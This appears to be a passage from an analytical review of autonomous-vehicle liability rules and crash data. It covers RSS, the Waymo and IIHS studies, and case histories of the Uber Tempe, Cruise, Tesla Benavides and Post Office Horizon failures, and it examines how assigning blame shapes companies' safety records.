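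Di and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Jain and Singh that a liability rule is efficient if and only if it is based on negligence. An efficient rule leads both sides to take the care that minimises total cost. By this result, comparative negligence could already do what Wansley wants. But such results assume that people drive as carefully as the law requires. If every other driver stops at red lights, a developer that takes less care than the law requires is the only careless party and pays for everything. Real drivers sometimes run red lights anyway, and each time one does, the developer's share of the liability falls. A court would also have to know how well a careful developer's car should cope with a driver who runs a light, which is hard to establish without logs that the developer has little reason to keep.

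Contact responsibility would also raise costs for a developer that does everything right. In the example, its yearly bill rises from $1 million to $3.5 million, while other drivers and their insurers become $4 million better off. Fordham IPLJ's *Navigating the Legal Landscape* (2024), a law student's post, warns that strict liability could deter manufacturers from building the cars. It adds that tort law typically reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, which is an odd category for cars that seem safer than human drivers. If they are safer, deploying them more slowly would also mean more deaths.

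An article from the Cato Institute predicts the opposite for a related scheme. If manufacturers paid for accidents, the safest automated cars would be cheaper to buy than conventional ones, which could speed up their adoption. That works because makers of conventional cars would also have to include the cost of accidents in their prices. Wansley's rule applies only to automated vehicles, so a robotaxi company would pay when a careless human driver hit its car, and the maker of the human's car would not. The safer product would therefore bear a cost that its competitor doesn't, unless lawmakers extended the rule to both.

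Some developers may already have enough reasons to prevent these crashes. In the example, the developer would build the software even at a 20 percent share if the crashes it prevented would also have cost the developer $0.9 million a year in repairs, lost service and bad publicity. That is plausible for a robotaxi company, because it owns its cars and a light knock can disable an exposed sensor. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in the US reports in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Jang attributes the imbalance to fleet companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

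Bad publicity after a crash can cost a company far more than towing the car. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her. Although the other vehicle started the accident, Cruise stopped its driverless service that month and never recovered, partly because it had left the dragging out of its accounts of the crash. A company that sells cars to the public for drivers to supervise is less exposed to these costs, because the owner or an insurer pays for repairs and a collision in which another driver ran a red light seldom makes the news.

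### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can also build a division of fault into the software. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a mathematical definition of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that a car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, so no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. They aim instead for a car that will never be part of the cause of an accident and that is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They present the model as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

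The best-known part of RSS is a minimum following distance. The car behind must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and might be accelerating at up to *a* until it does. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

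Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers up to 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. If the rear car takes a full second to respond, the gap must be at least 56.5 metres. Slower software can therefore satisfy the rule by following about 16 metres further back.

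A larger gap doesn't help when another car crosses on red. RSS has other rules for that case, and they don't excuse an automated car from responding just because it has priority. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) lists five rules. One is that drivers give right of way and don't take it, so the automated car must still respond if another car runs a stop sign. The fifth requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

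But RSS assigns responsibility to whichever party failed to make the proper response, according to a separate Mobileye document on implementing the model, and the proper response allows for the response time ρ. If regulators set that time at one second, a car that could have braked after half a second but took the full second has still responded in time. The following-distance rule also puts the duty on the car behind, so a lead car that brakes for no reason, but no harder than *B*, hasn't broken it. Checking a fleet against these rules shows whether each car met its obligations, but not how often other people's mistakes end in contact, how much speed the car lost before the impact, or whether it could have seen the danger earlier. A developer needs those measurements to make its cars better at avoiding crashes that others start.

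Some planning software leaves such crashes out at an earlier stage. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* describes a method that calculates everywhere other road users could go next, but excludes behaviour that would make them solely responsible for an accident. The 2018 paper supports this exclusion because a car can't avoid every situation in which others might hit it. A car that allowed for every possible offence would hardly move, but a planner of this kind wouldn't prepare for a driver running a red light until he had started to do it.

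RSS also affects how much data a developer thinks it needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to cut the risk of death to one in a billion per hour of driving, a thousandth of the risk with human drivers. Showing this from road data alone would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after any change to the planning software. With a formal model, they argue, developers could validate the sensing on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving and prove the rest. Their objection to mileage is serious, but a company that relied on the proof would have less use for records of crashes in which its car followed the rules.

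RSS should improve the log in one respect. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that after an accident a company would need to show only that its car had made no sensing mistake. To do so, the company must have stored what the sensors detected and when, and those records could reveal part of a half-second delay. Highways Magazine quotes him saying "the ability to assign fault is the key". A log kept to assign fault in this way is more useful to an engineer than one that records only who was in charge.

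### Liability claims and crash counts

Insurance records already contain a measure of fault. A third-party liability claim is a demand that an insured party pay for somebody else's injury or damage, so people mostly make one when they think that party was to blame. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers insured by Swiss Re. Property-damage claims were 88 percent less frequent for Waymo and injury claims 92 percent less frequent, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). When the comparison was limited to drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo (2024) took the study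 as strong evidence that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions.

Claims are useful data because they include many crashes that nobody reported to the police and select crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. The mileage figures for human drivers are often the least reliable part of the comparison. The first study of this kind found that Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, over 3.8 million miles, while human drivers had 3.26 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the human figure relied on estimates of insured drivers' annual mileage, which may be inaccurate.

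On Wansley's argument, the filter itself is the problem. If a driver runs a red light, hits a robotaxi and accepts the blame, he makes no claim against the company, so the measure leaves out the crash and anything the robotaxi did too late.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, counted crashes regardless of who caused them. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed those on private property, those in which a human was driving, those that weren't crashes, and two with no usable narrative, which left 736.

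Most of these crashes were minor, because the order then required companies to report almost any contact. Human drivers, by contrast, often don't call the police even about crashes that do real damage. The three researchers therefore read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which makes the automated cars look worse.

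The comparison with human drivers covered only Waymo, because no other company had published adequate mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

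| What the measure counts | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury claims against the car's insurer (Di Lillo and colleagues) | 92 percent lower |
| Property-damage claims against the car's insurer (Di Lillo and colleagues) | 88 percent lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle (Teoh and colleagues) | 91 percent lower |
| Being rear-ended (Teoh and colleagues) | 40 percent lower |
| All police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 68 percent lower |

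The studies cover different periods and use different human drivers, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes where its car would normally be to blame and smallest in those where another driver ran into it. A company that published only the first three rows would be reporting accurate figures but omitting the type of crash where it has the most room to improve.

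Mixing fault-based rates with rates for all crashes is worse. The IIHS researchers thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 crashes per million miles. Comparing that rate with the 4.06 for human drivers, which includes crashes that were not their fault, would make Waymo appear 95 percent safer.

The IIHS comparison has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Waymo's service covered only part of each urban area, and the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so its 81 percent reduction in injury crashes comes partly from having fewer people to hurt. The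 human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car is as safe as it could be.

The data also stop at the end of 2024. Waymo's mileage grew even more steeply in 2025, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts service later. Waymo's own 2025 comparison covers only slightly more driving, 56.7 million miles. Jang reports that the largest reduction in that comparison was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

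### Who writes the account of the crash

To decide who was mainly to blame, the IIHS researchers had to rely on the narratives in the crash reports, which the companies write. Nearly all the narratives had something redacted, and a few were redacted completely.

Jang found signs that a company's wording can affect which vehicle a reader identifies as the striking one. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify from the narratives whether the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle or was struck by it. The instructions were to go by the geometry of the contact and never by fault. Jang then compared the answers with a separate part of the report, where the company marks which areas of each vehicle made contact. The contact areas showed the automated vehicle as the striking one in 26 crashes. The model classified only seven of those the same way, and Jang concludes that its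 answers shifted towards the companies' framing.

Contact areas can mislead too. If another car cuts in and clips a robotaxi's front bumper, the damage may look as if the robotaxi hit the other car. Human readers may also be harder to sway than the model was. Even so, a gap of 19 crashes out of 26 is a good reason to treat the IIHS's ten out of 64 as a low estimate. Its overall figure of 68 percent is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who struck whom.

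The narratives also leave out details. The form recorded an air bag deployment in 112 crashes, but Jang found that the model had classed 20 of them as too minor to report because the narrative didn't mention the air bag. The IIHS researchers avoided this error by treating every recorded air bag deployment as reportable.

When Jang relied on the contact areas alone, automated vehicles still did well. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The driverless figure covers every company that filed reports. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but that estimate is based on few crashes and has a wide margin of error. The ratio compares types of crash and doesn't measure how often the cars crash. A car that kept braking for no reason would get hit from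 behind more often, which would make its ratio look better.

### A badly towed truck

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, objects to letting companies decide which crashes count. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he gives the example of two robotaxis from one company that hit the same vehicle during a single tow. Nobody was hurt. The company described the towed vehicle as "improperly" positioned, but later issued a recall to fix the problem, which Koopman considers an admission of a safety defect.

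In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. It began installing a fix the same month and recalled the older software in February 2024.

Waymo blamed the improper towing of the truck and still found and repaired the fault in its own software. That counts against the simplest version of the claim that blaming the other party stops a developer from looking. But two of its robotaxis hit the same truck, which made the fault hard to miss. If only one had, the bad towing might have seemed a sufficient explanation. Someone who read about the towing but not the recall would not have learned that the software was also at fault.

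Koopman describes another crash in which a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding oncoming car, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault, but Koopman replies that the robotaxi's decision to turn was still a bad one. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* examines how companies describe crashes in which their vehicles had little time to react. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said that a driver had "suddenly" opened the door of a parked car and that contact was unavoidable. Koopman answers that avoiding a crash takes more than fast reactions. A careful driver might have slowed down or moved over before any door opened, and a log that begins when the door moves won't show whether the robotaxi should have done so.

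He also thinks court findings are a poor substitute for a company's own judgment. They can take years. A settlement usually leaves fault undecided, so a company can pay to avoid a finding. An injured cyclist with a small claim may not find a lawyer to argue that the robotaxi was to blame. States also divide fault by different rules, so identical crashes could count differently in Florida and California.

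Koopman would count deaths per mile regardless of fault, dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. He assigned Waymo a third of a death for a three-vehicle crash and a seventh for a seven-vehicle crash, or 0.47 in total. He called this roughly comparable to a human driver, for whom he gave 0.63 at 100 million miles. That comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because 0.63 is the probability that an average driver would have at least one fatal crash over that distance. The expected number of fatal crashes, at the rate he assumes, is one. Waymo would then be at about half the human rate, although Koopman notes that there is far too little data to be confident.

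Koopman's larger fear is that a car could be blameless and still dangerous. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unpredictably that human drivers keep running into it. It could crash twice as often as human drivers without ever being at fault. The IIHS data don't show this happening at Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers' cars. With only 13 rear-end crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, but a doubling is very unlikely. Only a measure that includes crashes that weren't the car's fault can detect the danger Koopman describes. He would accept a fault-based measure alongside it if independent reviewers assigned the blame.

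### Waymo's record on other people's mistakes

Waymo is also the best counterexample to Wansley's argument. It is less liable when another driver is careless, yet it has studied and published such crashes for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles and included contacts that no insurer or police force would normally hear about, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Waymo's current safety figures also count crashes regardless of fault.

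Waymo has also tested its software on crashes that other people started. It reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that occurred around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated what its software would have done in place of the drivers. In 2021 it reported that its car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When its car replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In most of the rest, someone hit it from behind. Because Waymo ran the simulations on its own software and chose to publish the results, they are weak evidence of how the cars perform, but much better evidence that Waymo was studying crashes that other people start.

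The IIHS figures allow a rough check using on-road data. When two human drivers collide and one is mainly to blame, the crash counts once for the driver at fault and once for the other driver. A car that never caused a collision but was no better than a human at avoiding other people's mistakes should therefore have about half the human rate of two-vehicle crashes, or 1.41 per million miles instead of 2.82. Waymo's rate was 1.02, including the crashes its cars caused. On this estimate, they avoided at least 28 percent of the collisions that human drivers would have had because of other drivers' mistakes, with a margin of error from 4 to 44 percent. Driving on slower streets could account for some of that reduction.

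Waymo's cars therefore probably also avoid some crashes that other road users would have caused, and the company achieved this without contact responsibility. Wansley could still be right that it would prevent more if it had to pay for every crash. Better software would have prevented some of the 54 crashes in which Waymo's car was not the main contributor, but nobody outside the company has the logs needed to work out how many.

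Waymo's reasons for investing may also not apply to other companies. Waymo carries paying passengers, repairs its own cars and needs each new city to trust it. Koopman doubts that companies struggling to catch up will put the same effort into crashes that don't count against them. Without those companies' mileage figures, outsiders can't calculate their crash rates to check this.

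## Accident investigations in which a human was blamed first

Nobody outside Waymo can replay its crashes, but after a few well-known accidents, investigators or lawyers got to read the company's records. By then, somebody had usually blamed a person. The records give far more detail than a crash report about what the company knew beforehand and what it repaired afterwards.

### What Elish claimed

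The moral crumple zone is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that with automated systems, the moral crumple zone protects the technology instead.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank that operators used to infer it stayed full throughout. Managers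 had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

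Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. She doesn't say that the operators did nothing wrong, or that people always blame the human. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't have known that it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

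She also limits her argument to how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She suggests that these perceptions may influence the law through news coverage and official reports. Her two main cases offer little support for the separate idea that they also lead companies to collect less safety data. Newspapers blamed the operators, but investigators still studied the machines. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called for more attention to how people interact with control systems, and the French investigators of Flight 447 examined the aircraft's feedback to its pilots as well as the pilots' mistakes.

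Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot hasn't malfunctioned by that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A company that sorted its incidents by the same standard would record bad handovers as human errors and might never study them as a group.

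### Uber in Tempe: the operator and the log

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. Elish quotes the city's police chief, who told a reporter soon afterwards that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

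The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended one further inquiry, an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, would or should have seen. With the company cleared, prosecutors still had to decide whether Vasquez was criminally liable.

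Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment more than five years after the crash. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years of supervised probation and made restitution for the victims' economic losses a condition. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil jury examined the software in that family's case.

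The National Transportation Safety Board did examine it. Uber held most of the data. The police obtained warrants for it and took a memory card from one of the car's cameras before dawn. But Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes an officer telling Uber's staff at the scene that he would need the company as a partner in the investigation. Uber gave the Board the sensor data, the video and a playback of what the software had done. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) used these to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision.

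| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
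| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

An engineer would want this sort of log for the late brake at the red light. Uber recorded so much because it needed the data to develop the car.

The log also contained strong evidence against Vasquez. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the inward-facing camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash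 or make it less severe. It estimated that she would have had to brake hard about two seconds before impact. She therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests, although she was doing a job that people do badly.

### Pedestrians the software left to the operator

The Board's account of the software differs greatly from the criminal case. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also had no category for a pedestrian intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it recognised her as a pedestrian and tracked her continuously, which it never did.

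When the software finally recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for a second to check for a false alarm. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, leaving the operator to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's standard braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

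Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators often met people crossing mid-block, and the company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. But it had not designed its software to account for jaywalkers. In effect, Uber had made operators responsible for watching for them before anyone was hurt. This probably delayed the repair more than anything the police said later, because the engineers could put off the problem as long as the operators kept coping.

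The company had also made its operators responsible for the risk of distraction, and its records were less complete as a result. Managers could watch video from the inward-facing cameras, but they did so infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired the other nine.

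But Uber kept a record of a video check only if it found a violation, so nobody could tell whether the 18 came from 50 checks or 5,000, or whether phone use was rising. This mattered because in September and October 2017 Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Two of the operators it fired told Wired that they would never have taken out their phones with a colleague beside them. Records designed to identify rule-breakers were enough to discipline individuals, but nobody could use them to tell whether the new staffing had made distraction more common. This is the clearest example in the Tempe file of blame leading to worse data.

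The second operator had also collected data, using a laptop to note anything odd the car did while the first operator watched the road. After the change, the remaining operator had to watch the road and note such events with one or two taps on a tablet. Uber told the Board that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough to combine with watching the road.

### Incidents nobody had read

Some of Uber's failure to investigate had little to do with blaming operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the company's self-driving truck division, warned executives and lawyers about the cars by email. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he complained that incidents were "ignored" and that senior managers left logs unreviewed for days or weeks. He described a car that had driven along a pavement for several metres, and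 a near miss in which another vehicle had to swerve to avoid an Uber prototype. He wanted the company to review every incident immediately, however minor, and to cut the fleet by up to 85 percent.

Miller described neglect in the email. Uber was adding miles as fast as it could and had more incidents than its managers had time to read about, whoever was at fault. Wired reports that former employees remembered leaders telling them to "crush miles" in 2017, when Uber was trying to catch up with Google.

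Uber's incident list would also have looked reassuring to anyone who sorted it by fault. The NTSB obtained records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had struck the Uber car, 25 times from behind. The list included only two in which the Uber car had struck something, and the near miss that Miller described would not have counted as a crash at all. (His email also said that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which is hard to square with 37 incidents in 18 months. He was probably including damage done while people were driving.)

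### Repairs before the verdict

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then its engineers had changed the software to keep a record of where an object had been even if its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block. The software no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if that could only soften an impact. The engineers had also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When they simulated the Tempe crash with the software of September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The company put a second person back in each car and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove.

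All this happened before Polk cleared the company and long before Vasquez pleaded guilty. Blaming the operator evidently didn't stop Uber from repairing its software. But Arizona had suspended Uber's permission to test, the international press was covering the case, and federal investigators were telling the company about problems as they found them. A company that could quietly blame an operator for a broken headlight would face none of this pressure.

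The Board's conclusions complicate the contrast between blame and learning. By law it investigates without assigning fault, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. It still named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Taken alone, the probable cause suggests that the operator was to blame, but all six of the Board's recommendations went to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle agencies and one to Uber. The Board continued its inquiry after identifying a human as the main cause because it also had to ask how to prevent future crashes.

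### Cruise: right about the other driver

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and drove away. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began its usual manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

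The robotaxi's cameras had recorded the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the crash.

Cruise told journalists about the hit-and-run driver and showed them a clip that ended before the dragging. Its staff took a longer video to meetings with regulators, intending to show it without explaining it. A poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

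The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the accident. They kept repeating that a human had caused it and left out what the car had done afterwards. This is close to direct evidence that an argument over fault can distort what a company discloses. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to deceive regulators. Cruise paid for the firm's report, so its view of the company's motives deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

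Cruise filed the crash report that NHTSA's order required, but the report was false because its narrative left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Even when a law requires companies to report crashes regardless of fault, a company can still write its account with fault in mind.

Blaming the other driver doesn't seem to have stopped Cruise from recording or studying the crash. The company had the data within hours, and in November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The recall came after the suspension, though, so nobody can tell how quickly Cruise would have fixed the software if the dragging had stayed private. The information Cruise withheld mattered mostly to outsiders, such as regulators deciding whether its cars should be on the road and competitors whose cars might also pull over after a crash.

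### Benavides v. Tesla: data that Tesla said it didn't have

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was easy to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he told the police about the phone.

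Minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data, including video and a record of what Autopilot had detected. The police asked Tesla for data from the crash but didn't receive this package. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it did not have the package. The plaintiffs' lawyers then hired an expert, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the transmission. Tesla afterwards found its own copy. Tesla's lawyers conceded that it had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

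The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not adequately warned the driver, and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on that road. Tesla answered that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because the driver was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

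Lawyers could draw opposite lessons from the verdict. More than four-fifths of the award against Tesla was punitive damages, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to have its cars transmit less data. But the missing data also became part of the case against Tesla, and the jury heard how the plaintiffs had found it. Jurors didn't explain their award, so nobody knows how much of it reflected the dispute over data and how much reflected the design of Autopilot.

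The case supports the theory that lawsuits bring out information. The police had focused on a driver who admitted being distracted, and without a lawsuit nobody would have had much reason to take the car's computer apart. The lawsuit revealed the data only because the car had recorded it and the plaintiffs could afford an expert and refused to settle with Tesla. The year before, Tesla had settled another prominent case, over the death of Autopilot user Walter Huang, just before the trial.

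It is harder to credit the lawsuit with fixing Autopilot, because Tesla's December 2023 recall followed NHTSA's investigation and came well before the verdict. Blame also doesn't explain the missing data very well. Tesla's defence depended on McGee being at fault, which gave it a motive to withhold evidence about the car, but a large company can also lose a file by accident. The public record supports the claim that Tesla had a motive better than the claim that it acted on it.

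### Horizon: a debt instead of an error report

The British Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches in 1999. The company that became Fujitsu's British arm built the software, which involved no AI. Independent operators called subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

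A standard contract from 1994, which predated the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. On its face, this required the Post Office to show that they had done something wrong, but in practice it treated an unexplained shortfall as proof. From 2005, subpostmasters who disputed a shortfall could no longer set it aside in a separate branch account. To open the next accounting period, they had to pay the money or accept it as a debt, and Horizon had no button to record a dispute. A shortfall that might have come from a software error was therefore recorded as money the subpostmaster owed.

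Fujitsu held the data that could have settled these disputes. It kept a detailed record of branch transactions and a log of known errors, which its support engineers used to diagnose faults. The Post Office could request the transaction records, but its contract covered only a limited number of requests a year, and in many prosecutions it never obtained them. More than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

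Fujitsu's engineers repaired some of the errors. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, affected branches from 2000 until engineers fixed it in 2006. But the Post Office and its investigators mostly didn't go back to check whether a known error explained a particular subpostmaster's debt, and prosecutors continued to treat the software as reliable.

Of these four cases, Horizon best supports the claim that fault rules suppress safety data, because blame clearly came before the failure to investigate. The contract determined who would pay, so the Post Office could recover the money without finding out what had gone wrong. Concealment explains more of the later failures. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had produced false balances in dozens of branches. The meeting note listed the risk to court cases in which subpostmasters were challenging Horizon's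 data. In 2013, after the Post Office had set up regular calls to collect reports of Horizon problems in one place, a barrister advising it wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes. He warned the Post Office that it had a duty to record and keep such material.

Those calls were a sensible safety measure, and they immediately produced documents that could help people the Post Office had prosecuted. The Post Office came to fear such evidence, as Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to. It had blamed operators for more than a decade, which made the fear worse because every newly acknowledged bug cast doubt on old convictions as well as current debts.

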